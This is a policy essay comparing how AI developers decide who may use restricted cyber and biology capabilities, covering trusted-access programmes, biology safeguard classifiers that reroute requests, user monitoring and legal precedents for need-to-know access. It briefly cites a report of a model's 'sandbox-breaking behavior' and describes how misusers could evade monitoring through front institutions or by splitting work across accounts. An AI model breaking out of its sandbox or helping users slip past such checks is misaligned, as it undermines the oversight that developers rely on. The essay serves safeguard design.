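Rosalind Biodefense comes closest to access by need, because applicants propose a project. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (copy of June 19, 2026) offers sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind for work such as epidemiological modelling, screening and early detection of outbreaks. On the application form, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* (copy of the same date), applicants state who is involved, what they will do, when and where they will do it, and why AI is "meaningfully useful" for the work. They also answer questions about biosecurity, access controls and the team's readiness.

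Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first recipients, had a fairly strong need. It builds software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, so that suppliers don't unknowingly make something dangerous. It wanted to test GPT-Rosalind in systems that analyse sequences and produce threat assessments. A model that refused to discuss what makes a sequence dangerous would be of little use for this.

But OpenAI chooses among proposals much as a research funder would. It asks for a budget, a clear public benefit and a plan for sharing the results, and it is especially interested in projects where AI can improve the speed, quality or scale of the work. That is a lower standard than requiring a project to need the model. The tasks OpenAI has in mind include literature synthesis and scientific communication, much of which an ordinary model can do. Applicants also seem to need a proposal only for free use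 of GPT-Rosalind, since an eligible organisation can apparently get access through the ordinary review without asking for sponsorship.

OpenAI receives too many applications to give rejected applicants detailed feedback. They may revise and resubmit a proposal, but they may have to guess whether the project, the team or the security arrangements caused the refusal.

When it launched the scheme, OpenAI also gave selected US government and allied partners with "approved public health and biodefense missions" access to GPT-Rosalind. A mission belongs to an agency and can last for decades, so this is mostly access by role. But the institutions OpenAI named did have particular work in mind. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was designing and evaluating possible medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intended to speed up its screening of mutant enzymes, partly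 to characterise emerging biological threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations was trying to develop vaccines faster, including for the Ebola outbreak at the time. OpenAI didn't say whether it limited their access to this work.

### How Anthropic reroutes biology requests

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* (September 2026) explains that they have different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only through trusted-access programmes.

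When a Fable user asks about biology, a safeguard classifier checks for restricted tasks and harmful outputs. If it detects either, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, which answers instead. In August 2026, the restricted subjects included virology, toxicology and molecular design.

To build the classifier, Anthropic writes rules about which biological content to allow, creates training data from those rules and trains the classifier on it. The classifier is meant to catch clearly harmful and dual-use content. As a safety margin, it also catches some content that is very likely harmless, because Anthropic would rather block that than let dangerous requests through.

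Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On August 7 it introduced a classifier with a smaller safety margin, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Students, clinicians and patients asking about their lab results benefited. Professional biologists gained much less, because Anthropic deliberately kept dual-use research blocked. It said Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Fable 5.2, released in November, also blocked most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). However, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1.

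Even a classifier that recognised toxicology perfectly would block some legitimate research, such as the work behind captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that Anthropic uses as an example. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide dated September 5, quotes Anthropic's documentation on what users see. They get a notice that the model has switched and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus until they switch back. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. The classifier also scans connected files, search results and stored memory, so a paper in a shared folder about a toxin might trigger it even if the question is harmless. API developers receive a refusal and can have the request retried automatically on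 another model.

The guide also reports that when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Anthropic's safeguards on its own benchmark, they blocked 94.2% of the hazardous prompts.

Rerouting is less disruptive than a refusal because the user still gets an answer. But it doesn't depend on who is asking. A virologist at a vaccine company and a stranger with bad intentions both get Opus 5's answer, unless one of them has joined a programme with different safeguards.

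### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic says that programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives "life science professionals" access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. In early September it was an "invite-only beta" for advanced researchers, according to an Anthropic description quoted by IntuitionLabs. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (copy of November 17, 2026) says life-sciences researchers can now apply.

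A developer that sends out invitations chooses among people and institutions it has already heard of, so someone with an urgent need but no reputation cannot make their case. An application form gives them that chance, though how much it helps depends on what Anthropic asks. Anthropic's short descriptions of the programme mention a profession and vetted organisations, but not a particular project or any requirement to show that Opus 5's answers were inadequate.

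Anthropic could easily add such a test, as it has for Specialized Access in cyber. Fable already labels each answer from Opus 5, so a laboratory could record which questions the classifier rerouted and explain where the weaker answers fell short.

According to IntuitionLabs, which cites Anthropic's guide for developers, approved users of Mythos 5.1 are still subject to classifiers that cover the same categories as Fable 5's. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. In November it let eligible cyber customers keep an existing exemption from data retention when using Mythos 5.2, but it mentioned no such exception for life scientists. Data retention could put off a drug company that treats its unpublished molecules as trade secrets.

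Anthropic reviews biological research project by project in another programme, AI for Science, but that programme gives out free credits. According to an undated Anthropic help page, the company considers the team's credentials and institution, the potential impact of the research, and what Anthropic's model could add to the proposed use. It also screens out research that could enable harm. Researchers cannot get non-public models through the programme. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) reports that most of the scientists it had supported by August 2026 worked in biology.

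Anthropic has experience judging biological projects on their content, in a programme it describes as high-volume. This is some evidence that a developer can run such a review. It is weaker evidence that the review would be good enough to decide who gets Mythos, because a mistake there could do far more harm than wasting some credits.

### How biology differs from cyber

Individuals have fewer ways to get access in biology than in cyber. OpenAI's biology form offers access only to organisations, and Rosalind Biodefense invites applications from research teams. Anthropic's position is less clear, because it invites "life sciences researchers" to apply but says Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations.

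The difference may partly reflect the evidence available in each field. Someone who finds software flaws at home can build a public record of them. Much biological work requires a laboratory, and the institution that runs it already has to supervise the work. This reasoning applies less well to computational biology, which a person can do alone with a computer.

OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red cover different kinds of cyber work, but in biology OpenAI mostly separates users by model. Its biology application form includes vaccine development and compliance work in the same list of approved uses. Researchers have proposed risk levels for biological tools, but OpenAI doesn't ask for stronger evidence on its form when the approved use is more dangerous.

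In both fields, some outputs stay blocked after approval, whatever the user's role or need. Help Net Security reported in October that Anthropic still blocks approved red teams from deploying ransomware, and OpenAI's Special Access Program blocks outputs associated with weaponisation.

The benefit of approval is harder to judge in biology than in cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, Anthropic published how often its safeguards interrupted the same attack challenges at different levels of access. The nearest biological equivalent on its Mythos 5.2 page is a benchmark of scientific research tasks, on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The benchmark isn't designed around dual-use biology, so the small gap doesn't measure how much a virologist gains from approval.

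The companies also disclose less about who gets access for biology than for cyber, where both have given at least rough numbers of participants. OpenAI's biology forms and announcements name a few recipients but give no totals, and Anthropic's Mythos page refers only to "a set of vetted organizations". None of these pages gives the number of applicants refused, and OpenAI's form doesn't explain how the company decides whether a purpose fits an institution's mission. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether that condition excludes many institutions or almost none.

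## The case for access by role or status

A developer can establish that a firm exists, that the firm employs certified testers, or that a scientist has published on influenza, but it is much less able to judge whether the firm's next job or the scientist's next experiment requires a restricted capability. Supporters of access by role therefore argue that the developer should focus on checking people and institutions, and let them choose which lawful work to do.

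### Checks that a developer can make once

A role leaves records that other people made for reasons unrelated to AI access, such as a company's entry in a public register, an accreditation body's list of members, a journal article, or credit for reporting a software flaw. An impostor might need years to build such a record, but could write a convincing project description in an afternoon. The record also stays accurate for longer than a project description. A testing firm accredited in March will normally still be accredited in September, though its staff may have finished a dozen jobs by then.

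The difference grows with the number of users. Suppose a programme has 5,000 users and each begins one new piece of work a month. A developer that renews role checks annually would make 5,000 checks a year, while one that reviews every piece of work would make 60,000. At an hour per review, that would keep more than thirty people busy full time. A large developer could afford the salaries, but it might struggle to find thirty people able to judge such varied work.

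Programmes are already about this big. In November 2026, The Vanguard USA reported OpenAI's statement that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. When OpenAI announced its expansion in April, it said it wanted to rely less on manual decisions and to validate users and use cases in "more automated and more objective ways". Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

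OpenAI also argues that defenders need access urgently. In February, its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It concluded that defenders should have the best tools first. By October 21, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was describing a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities spread. If that is right, a month spent reviewing a project leaves defenders a month less to use the tools before that happens. OpenAI sells the access, so it has a commercial reason to prefer a rule that admits many customers quickly, but the argument about time would also apply to a provider with no commercial interest.

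However, the checks that are easiest to automate verify identity rather than role. Software can match a face to a passport in seconds, but deciding whether someone's record of reported flaws is good enough usually takes a person who knows the field. OpenAI's February post called the programme "identity and trust-based", and in November Daybreak Blue still did not list proof of role as a requirement for individuals. A developer that fully follows the scale argument therefore ends up with something weaker than access by role.

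### Work that nobody can list in advance

A defender who finds an intruder in her network doesn't yet know what she will need to do. She may have to take apart malware, reproduce the exploit that let it in, or search every other server for the same flaw. A laboratory that receives samples from an unexplained outbreak can't say which protein it will need to study until it identifies the pathogen. If access depends on a documented task, both have to keep going back to the developer for approval while the damage spreads.

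Standing access appeals to national cyber agencies because they can't know which manufacturer's equipment criminals will attack next. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the operating system of MikroTik routers. The manufacturer released fixes, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. This account comes from the company that supplied the models, so it only illustrates the argument and doesn't show how much standing access helped.

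Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an October 2026 opinion article by two law students, describes a less flattering case. OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, was under attack for 48 hours. Frontier models helped it at first, but then their safety filters triggered and they refused to continue. OpenCode had applied for OpenAI's programme before the attack, and by coincidence OpenAI accepted it during the attack.

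This supports access by role up to a point, because nobody wants to start an application during an attack. But prior approval helps only those who thought to apply, and OpenCode was lucky with its timing. The students' proposed remedy is closer to access by need. Anyone under attack could call a government line and get monitored access to models without guardrails for, say, 72 hours. Role or identity would matter before an attack, since the US cybersecurity agency CISA already knows many likely victims. Nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations have signed up for its free vulnerability scans.

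The unpredictability argument works against a rule that makes applicants name each action or flaw, but less well against a rule that limits them to a set of systems. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped OpenAI develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these, 588 were previously unknown. No applicant could have listed those 588 flaws on a form, but "find and fix flaws in the Linux kernel" would have covered them all. However, such wording is close to a job description, like "vaccine development" on OpenAI's biology form, so a kernel maintainer approved for that project with no end date would have roughly the same access as under a role rule.

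### Keeping the developer out of the choice of projects

OpenAI made the neutrality argument in April, when it said that it designs its programme to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use", which means using "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification. It added that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

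"Practical" repeats the point about scale, but "appropriate" is about who should decide which projects get access. A developer that reviews projects has to rank them. It must decide whether a vaccine for a rare disease is worth more risk than a new test for a common one, and whether to help a researcher look for flaws in its largest customer's software or in spyware that a friendly government uses. The developer may have a commercial or political interest in these decisions, and applicants may never find out whether that interest affected the result. With fixed criteria, the developer can treat critics and customers alike, and rejected applicants can see which condition they failed.

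This argument supports published criteria that anyone may try to meet, and it counts against status in the narrower sense, where the developer picks its users by name. OpenAI used it against such selection in its April action plan. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* summarises the plan as arguing for giving advanced models to trusted defenders under tighter controls instead of restricting them to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing was such a group at the time.

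OpenAI has kept to the principle less closely as its models have grown more dangerous. Two days after the April announcement, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) already said that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In November OpenAI picked the first GPT-6 Cyber customers itself, although it planned to extend the model to all of Daybreak Red within weeks, according to CNA. OpenAI has not published its suitability checks for Red, so a refused firm cannot see which condition it failed. The neutrality argument is weakest for the most dangerous models, where the developer's judgement matters most.

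Even in its April statement, OpenAI said that access should depend on both who is using the systems and how, and it wanted "clearer signals of intent" for the riskier capabilities. Objective criteria are not neutral in their effects either, because a requirement such as a paid accreditation favours established institutions.

### Institutions that vouch for scientists

A developer can also let someone else judge projects. This is the main idea of *Know Your Scientist*, in which Feldman and colleagues adapt banking's "know your customer" rules. Those rules require banks to verify who their customers are and turn away people under sanctions.

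In their scheme, a researcher who wants to use a biological AI tool applies to her own institution rather than to the host, the organisation that runs the tool. The institution may be a university, a government laboratory, a hospital research centre, a non-profit institute or a company's research division. It confirms her identity and role, considers what she proposes to do, and vouches for her to the host. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and gives her access because one of them has vouched for her.

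Each host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research that is subject to oversight, a clean compliance record, or past dealings with the host. It would ask for more as the tool became more dangerous. It might require little for a small model of protein sequences, but limit a model that can design whole genomes to institutions that have shown they can supervise such work.

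Exclusion lists let hosts reject some applicants without judging their character. Hosts would refuse people and organisations on US government lists of sanctioned parties, foreign terrorist organisations and entities subject to export restrictions, along with anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

An independent researcher or visiting scholar needs a sponsor. The sponsoring institution submits the request, vets the person and the proposed use, and takes responsibility for supervision. If the guest misuses the tool, the sponsor's standing with hosts suffers. Feldman and colleagues add that a refusal to sponsor someone is itself a sign of risk. That inference seems hasty. A sponsor takes the blame for misuse and may gain nothing from a guest's success, so a university could turn away a trustworthy stranger.

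The penalties are meant to make institutions careful. An institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users could lose access for all its staff, and hosts would share their exclusion lists so that it couldn't move to another tool. This gives institutions a strong incentive to vet people properly beforehand. But the penalties have the same drawback as OpenAI's biology terms, because an institution that reports misuse after it happens harms itself.

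The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a precedent. Federal law determines which agents it regulates and who may never handle them. Each laboratory registers, appoints a responsible official and decides which of its staff get access. But the Justice Department also carries out security risk assessments of individuals, so the government doesn't rely only on the laboratory's judgment. *Know Your Scientist* would normally rely on that judgment alone, though it suggests that a federal body could vet researchers who want the riskiest models.

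To the host, the scheme looks like access by role, since the host sees a trusted institution and a confirmed member of it. But the institution must also vouch for the proposed use, so Feldman and colleagues leave the question of purpose to people who know the applicant's work. This may be the best version of the neutrality argument, because the developer doesn't rank projects, and a biosafety committee that already reviews the researcher's experiments can tell whether her request makes sense. The scheme is still only a proposal, however. Feldman and colleagues ran no trial, and they leave review times, appeals and the exact criteria an institution must meet to whoever adopts it.

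### Choosing defenders by importance and maturity

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a different reason to consider status. It discusses "differential access", which means shaping access to AI so that cyber defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The aim is both to keep criminals out and to get capabilities to the defenders who will do the most good with them.

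IAPS sets out three approaches, which become more restrictive as the capability becomes more dangerous.

| Approach | Capability | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Early access for start-ups that build security tools for the energy sector |
| Manage Access | Medium risk | Verified defenders, in tiers | Vetted researchers may write exploits that prove a flaw is real |
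| Deny by Default | Higher risk | A select few | An operator keeps the model and runs simulated attacks for other organisations |

The developer first measures what the model can do and decides what it wants to achieve, such as fewer flaws in open-source software. It then assesses possible users on *maturity*, which is how secure an organisation is and how well it could use the capability, and *criticality*, which is how much others depend on it. Makers of major operating systems score high on both, so they get priority. Many power companies are critical but immature, so they need help with security and adoption, often through their vendors. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can be mature without being critical, so they get lower priority. Under Manage Access, they would be among the first to lose dual-use capabilities if the models suddenly became much more powerful.

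Criticality, like OpenAI's factor about the wider ecosystem, favours the maker of a popular operating system over the hospital administrator, regardless of how trustworthy each is. The maker's fixes reach more people, which is a good reason to serve it first if every additional user adds some risk of theft or misuse. But that isn't a reason to refuse the administrator once the AI developer can serve both safely.

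The framework also uses role to predict need. A model that is good at detecting intrusions suits a national response team, and one that finds unknown flaws suits software developers and security researchers. The AI developer can therefore match capabilities to kinds of work without reading a project plan. For uses that these categories miss, a defender can request a restricted capability for a specific, justified purpose, and the AI developer may end the access when the job is done. Like *Know Your Scientist*, the framework relies on role for most decisions and considers need directly in exceptional cases.

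### Whether monitoring covers what a role leaves out

A role is decent evidence that its holder can use the capability competently and is accountable, because the developer knows whom to blame and the holder has a career or a contract to lose. Competence and accountability don't show that the holder wants the capability for good work in a particular case. An accredited penetration tester could use an exploit against a former employer, and his accreditation would not reveal it.

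Supporters of access by role can reply that monitoring covers this gap. The developer admits people based on who they are, watches what they do and removes those who misbehave. OpenAI has built some of this into its terms. In April it warned that users of its more permissive models might face limits on "no-visibility uses", such as arrangements in which it keeps no record of prompts and answers. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Feldman and colleagues propose that hosts screen outputs and look for suspicious patterns over time, with a human review before anyone loses access.

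Monitoring identified users works well against some kinds of misuse. If a thief takes over a tester's account, its hours of use, volume of requests and targets are likely to change together. Requests for ransomware and scans of thousands of unrelated systems are easy to recognize as misuse. People who know that a developer can connect their names to their prompts also have a reason not to misuse the model.

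Access by role works poorly where good and bad use look alike. A penetration tester's commands are the same whether or not the system's owner has agreed to the test. To tell the difference, the developer needs to know which systems the tester may attack this week, which is part of a documented need. The same goes for biology, where Feldman and colleagues have hosts compare a user's conduct with a declared purpose. A developer that grants access purely by role has no declared purpose to compare conduct with. It can ask only whether someone in that role might plausibly act this way, and for a penetration tester or a virologist the answer is nearly always yes.

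Monitoring can also come too late. Closing an account prevents further requests, but the user keeps the exploit or protocol he already has. This is a bigger problem when the user needs one good answer than when he needs months of help. Feldman and colleagues concede that a patient insider, who does legitimate work while slowly collecting what he needs for something else, would be hard to detect. They also concede that a state could set up a front institution, which could then vouch for its own staff.

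## The case for access by documented need

Under access by role, a virologist keeps her access after she moves to a project that involves no dangerous virus, and a penetration tester keeps his between clients. Supporters of access by need think developers should not leave restricted capabilities open to people who don't currently need them. Computer scientists and governments reached similar views long ago about access to files, secrets and pathogens.

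### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". If a payroll program can open only the payroll file, a fault in it can't damage the customer database. If someone tampers with that database, investigators also have fewer programs to examine.

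Saltzer and Schroeder also argue that a system should refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. If a designer's mistake shuts out a legitimate user, that user will soon complain and someone will fix it, but a mistake that lets in the wrong user may go unnoticed. A developer that admits a whole profession makes the second kind of mistake and never learns which members had no use for the capability.

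This argument is less persuasive for an AI programme than for an office computer. An office worker who can't open a file knows whom to call, but a hospital administrator may give up if a developer refuses her access, and the developer then won't hear about the flaw she left untested.

Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules. If a design breaks one, its designers should check carefully that they have dealt with the resulting danger. Least privilege is therefore a good reason to ask why a tester with no client has a model that writes exploits, but there may be a good answer.

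### Secrets and pathogens

US rules on classified information add a test of need to a test of the person. *Access to Classified Information*, a presidential order, requires an employee to pass a background investigation, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have "a demonstrated need-to-know". The agency head or a designated official decides whether the employee is eligible. To establish need-to-know, someone within the executive branch must separately find that the employee requires specific classified information to carry out, or help with, a lawful and authorised government function. An analyst who studies shipping can't read files on missile design just because she has a high clearance.

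This definition includes most elements of a full need. The government function is the purpose, "requires" establishes necessity, and the reference to specific information limits the scope, but there is no end date.

The US law on dangerous pathogens, which underlies the Federal Select Agent Program, divides the work differently, with laboratories judging need and the government screening individuals. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, a laboratory needs a lawful purpose to register, and may then give access only to individuals it judges to "have a legitimate need to handle or use such agents and toxins". The laboratory sends their names to the Attorney General, whose staff search criminal, immigration and national security databases for people whom the law bars from handling these agents, or whom an agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or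 of working for a foreign power. The Secretary of Health and Human Services then tells the laboratory whether each person may have access. Nobody may handle an agent before that approval, according to *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| | Classified information | Dangerous pathogens |
|---|---|---|
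| Who checks the person | Agency head or designated official | Attorney General |
| Who decides on eligibility | Agency head or designated official | Health Secretary |
| Who decides on need | Someone within the executive branch | The registered laboratory |
| What the person must need | Specific information for a government function | To handle or use a listed agent or toxin |

Both regimes require a need even from people with a spotless record, and an urgent need doesn't normally make up for a bad record. The precedents therefore support adding need to a check on the person, but not a rule under which need alone is enough.

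But the check on the person has little to do with profession. The Attorney General's staff check whether a scientist belongs to a forbidden category, regardless of how good a microbiologist she is. This is closer to identity verification with an exclusion list than to access by role. Affiliation does matter, since people usually get access through a government agency or a registered laboratory. But an individual can also apply to register materials in her own name and go through the same checks. An AI developer could do something similar by verifying the identity of anyone who applies, turning away people on the exclusion lists, and asking the rest about their work.

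A developer that copied the pathogen rule would also copy its weakness. The laboratory knows the work best, but it hired the scientist to do that work and has little reason to find that she doesn't need the material. Still, the law requires someone to make a finding about each individual. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* doesn't list such a finding among its requirements.

### A statement of intended use

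*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), suggests how an AI developer might review need. The developer would first set a policy on which uses justify access to a dual-use capability, by studying how attackers might exploit it and weighing benefits against drawbacks. It could then ask each applicant for a statement of intended use and check it against that policy. The proposal is based on the review that many universities require for dual-use research, in which scientists submit their protocols to a committee for approval.

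After approval, the developer would check that the user's queries over time match the stated intention. Shah and colleagues list several warning signs, mostly from banking, such as a sudden rise in activity or a change in who owns the account. They also suggest penalties for evading the monitoring. They give the example of bank customers who split large transactions to stay under $10,000, the amount at which US banks must file a report. The authorities later made this splitting a crime. An AI user could similarly spread a suspicious project over several accounts.

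The developer would also vet the user. It could ask for government identification, check the user against lists of known terrorists and look at their past queries. So this proposal, like the two legal regimes, combines need with a check on the person. Shah and colleagues describe access control for AI as an emerging area with many unexplored options, and they do not report testing the review.

Under their proposal, access depends mainly on purpose. An applicant whose intended use fits the policy doesn't have to show that she couldn't do the work with an ordinary model. The same paper recommends a stricter rule for the developer's own staff, who would get access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model, only if they need it and only for as long as they need it. The difference is understandable, because a thief who stole the weights could remove every safeguard. But a necessity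 test with a time limit is also easier to run inside one company, where a manager can see what each engineer is working on.

### From the profession to the task

The argument for applying these ideas to AI begins with the fact that many people in a qualifying profession don't use its most dangerous tools. A hospital's security team might include someone who reviews log-in alerts, someone who teaches nurses to spot fraudulent emails and someone who negotiates with software suppliers. None of them writes exploits. Many biologists never work with a pathogen that could start an epidemic. This claim is based on what such jobs involve, not on a survey, but Anthropic's necessity test for its highest cyber tier partly reflects it.

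Someone's access to a capability carries risk even if they don't need it. A thief who takes over an idle tester's account gets the same model as one who takes over a busy tester's account, and may keep it longer because the owner isn't logging in to notice. The tester might also misuse his access after falling out with his employer or running into debt. While the account is idle, the developer accepts these risks even though no work is getting done.

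Supporters of access by role can reply that idle access works as insurance. OpenAI happened to approve OpenCode's application in the middle of an attack, and the company would have been better off having access before the attack began. This is a fair reply, but it is much more convincing for incident response, where an hour matters, than for designing a viral protein, which a laboratory plans months ahead.

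A documented project also gives the developer a stated purpose to monitor use against, which access by role does not. Suppose a penetration tester's grant names one hospital's network. If he uses the model against a bank's network, the developer can see that this doesn't match the grant without judging his character. He may have a new client and have forgotten to update the grant, but the developer knows what to ask him.

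This works only if the statement is honest about the target. A tester who wants to rob the hospital will name it, and his requests will match his grant. The developer would have to confirm the job with the hospital to catch him.

Finally, people outside the profession can qualify. The hospital administrator could show a reviewer the manufacturer's warning and the hospital's consent, and the fish farm with the unidentified virus could supply a veterinary report and samples. If access depended strictly on profession, the developer would reject both applicants without reviewing their evidence.

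### Questions that nobody has asked yet

The older regimes control things that already exist. An official can read a file before deciding who needs it, and a laboratory can count its vials. A model produces an answer only when someone asks for it, so a reviewer has to judge the need for unseen answers to questions the applicant may not have thought of yet.

Tying access to a documented need can make a grant too narrow to be useful. Suppose a developer lets a hospital's IT administrator test whether one announced flaw affects one server. It doesn't, but she notices that the server still has its factory password and shares a network with the infusion pumps. Her grant covers neither problem. If the developer had approved "securing the hospital" instead, she could follow up on both, but she could also ask for exploits against almost any product a hospital might own.

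Under the rules on classified information, agencies may waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers after finding in writing that access is consistent with national security. One plausible reason is that a historian can't tell which file matters until he has read it. Many security researchers and biologists also can't tell which information matters until they have seen it.

The pathogen rule suggests a partial solution. Under this rule, the laboratory decides whether a scientist needs to handle a listed agent, but it doesn't have to approve each question she investigates with that agent. A developer could similarly define cyber access by system, for example by allowing tests of any equipment on the hospital's network for two weeks. The administrator could then move from the server to the pumps, but her grant wouldn't cover other hospitals' networks.

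Shah and colleagues mention a design that would make such a boundary less of a nuisance. Much as in Wybitul's scheme, the system checks permissions only when a request involves a dual-use capability. The administrator would need her grant to get something like an exploit, but not to get help with her budget or with reading a log file.

Boundaries are harder to draw in biology. A developer can limit a grant to one virus, but a method for altering that virus's surface protein may also work on its relatives. Cyber has a milder form of this problem, since an exploit for the hospital's server will probably work on the same kind of server elsewhere. In both fields, the boundary limits what the model will help with, not what the user later does with the answer. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that few computer systems of their time tried to control information after its release, and that those attempts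 were incomplete. An honest reader who sees a "Top Secret" stamp knows not to pass the document on, and the threat of punishment gives others a reason to comply, but neither physically stops them.

### Renewable grants and emergency access

A supporter of need-based access can accept a fairly broadly worded grant if it is short. The administrator might get two weeks of access for work on her hospital's network. If she hasn't finished by then, she explains what she found and what remains, and the developer compares her account with its record of her requests. The developer then has better evidence than it had at the start, when it had only her plans.

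The pathogen regime requires renewal much less often. A laboratory's certificate of registration lasts at most three years, under eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*. Laboratories must resubmit the names of people with access at least every five years, mainly so that the government can repeat its database search. These intervals suit a laboratory that keeps the same samples for decades, but they would do little to limit a tester whose jobs last two weeks.

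The law is more helpful on emergencies. The U.S. Code lets the Health Secretary exempt a person from some or all of the requirements if a timely response to a public health emergency involving a listed agent requires it. The exemption lasts up to 30 days, and the Secretary may extend it once, for another 30, after reviewing whether it is still needed. In less extreme cases, a laboratory that shows good cause can ask for a faster background check.

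The law also provides for people who come across a dangerous agent without looking for one. A hospital laboratory can't register in advance for whatever a patient's blood might contain. The law therefore exempts clinical and diagnostic laboratories from registering for agents in diagnostic specimens, provided that they report what they identify and then transfer or destroy it as the regulations specify. An AI developer could treat unexpected discoveries similarly. If malware on a company's server turned out to exploit an unknown flaw, the developer could let the defender continue working on it for a day and require a report afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because the defender can't hand back or destroy what she has learned.

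The rules on classified information also allow emergency disclosure. An agency head may authorise disclosure to people who would otherwise be ineligible in order to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland. Officials must disclose as little as they can, to as few people as they can, and promptly tell the agency the information came from. For an AI programme, this would mean opening one capability to a few named people at the hospital and reviewing their use as soon as the attack was over.

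Saltzer and Schroeder proposed a general device called a prescript, a rule that someone must follow before getting access. It creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". A prescript might record who used a power, delay its use for a day, or require a second person to approve it. A developer could choose among these according to urgency, requiring a second person's approval for planned work but only a record and a later review during an attack.

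A criminal can claim to be under attack as easily as a victim can, and a developer with an hour to decide on emergency access can't investigate much. The developer would do best to verify likely victims beforehand and then let them report an emergency when one occurs. Doing so, however, means accepting part of the case for checking people in advance.

Short grants can expire in the middle of urgent work. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed this problem in ordinary computer systems, where cutting off a user at once may severely disrupt her work, while letting her finish may expose information that the owner now wants to protect. A developer could keep a grant open while it considers a renewal, as long as it has seen nothing suspicious. It would then need to limit how long the extension could last, or a tester could keep his access by submitting another form.

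Renewals also have to be fast. As of December 2, 2026, Anthropic aimed to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, and said that high demand was slowing the Red Team reviews. A two-week grant would be of little use to a tester who had to wait that long again for each extension. Renewals should take less time than first applications, because the developer has already checked the user's identity and has a record of the work, but it would still need enough reviewers. Anthropic already put a short time limit on Defense Access API keys, which customers had to replace at least every seven days, although its page gave no end date for the approval itself.

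## The case for asking more about need as risk rises

Reviewing every project is too slow for urgent work, and admitting a whole profession gives access to dangerous capabilities to people who aren't using them. Supporters of a graded mix try to avoid both problems by asking applicants little when a capability is harmless and asking about need only for the most dangerous ones.

The main argument is that a project review takes about as long for a safe tool as for a dangerous one, but prevents far more harm when the tool is dangerous. In the earlier example, a programme's 5,000 users began 60,000 pieces of work a year. If one in fifty required the most dangerous capabilities, reviewing only those would take 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one person. This approach saves time only if most work is low-risk and someone can tell which work is.

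Carter and Butchello developed this idea in detail in their January 2026 framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The framework covers biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data and produce predictions or designs, but not general-purpose models.

### Four risk levels and two forms of access

A developer assigns its tool one of four risk levels and decides whether to release the whole model (code, training data and weights) or keep it on a server and offer access through an API. The risk level and the form of access together determine who may use it.

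| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it through an API with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes from many species, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
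| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments on what their variants do | Identifiable, legitimate users whose specific project requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

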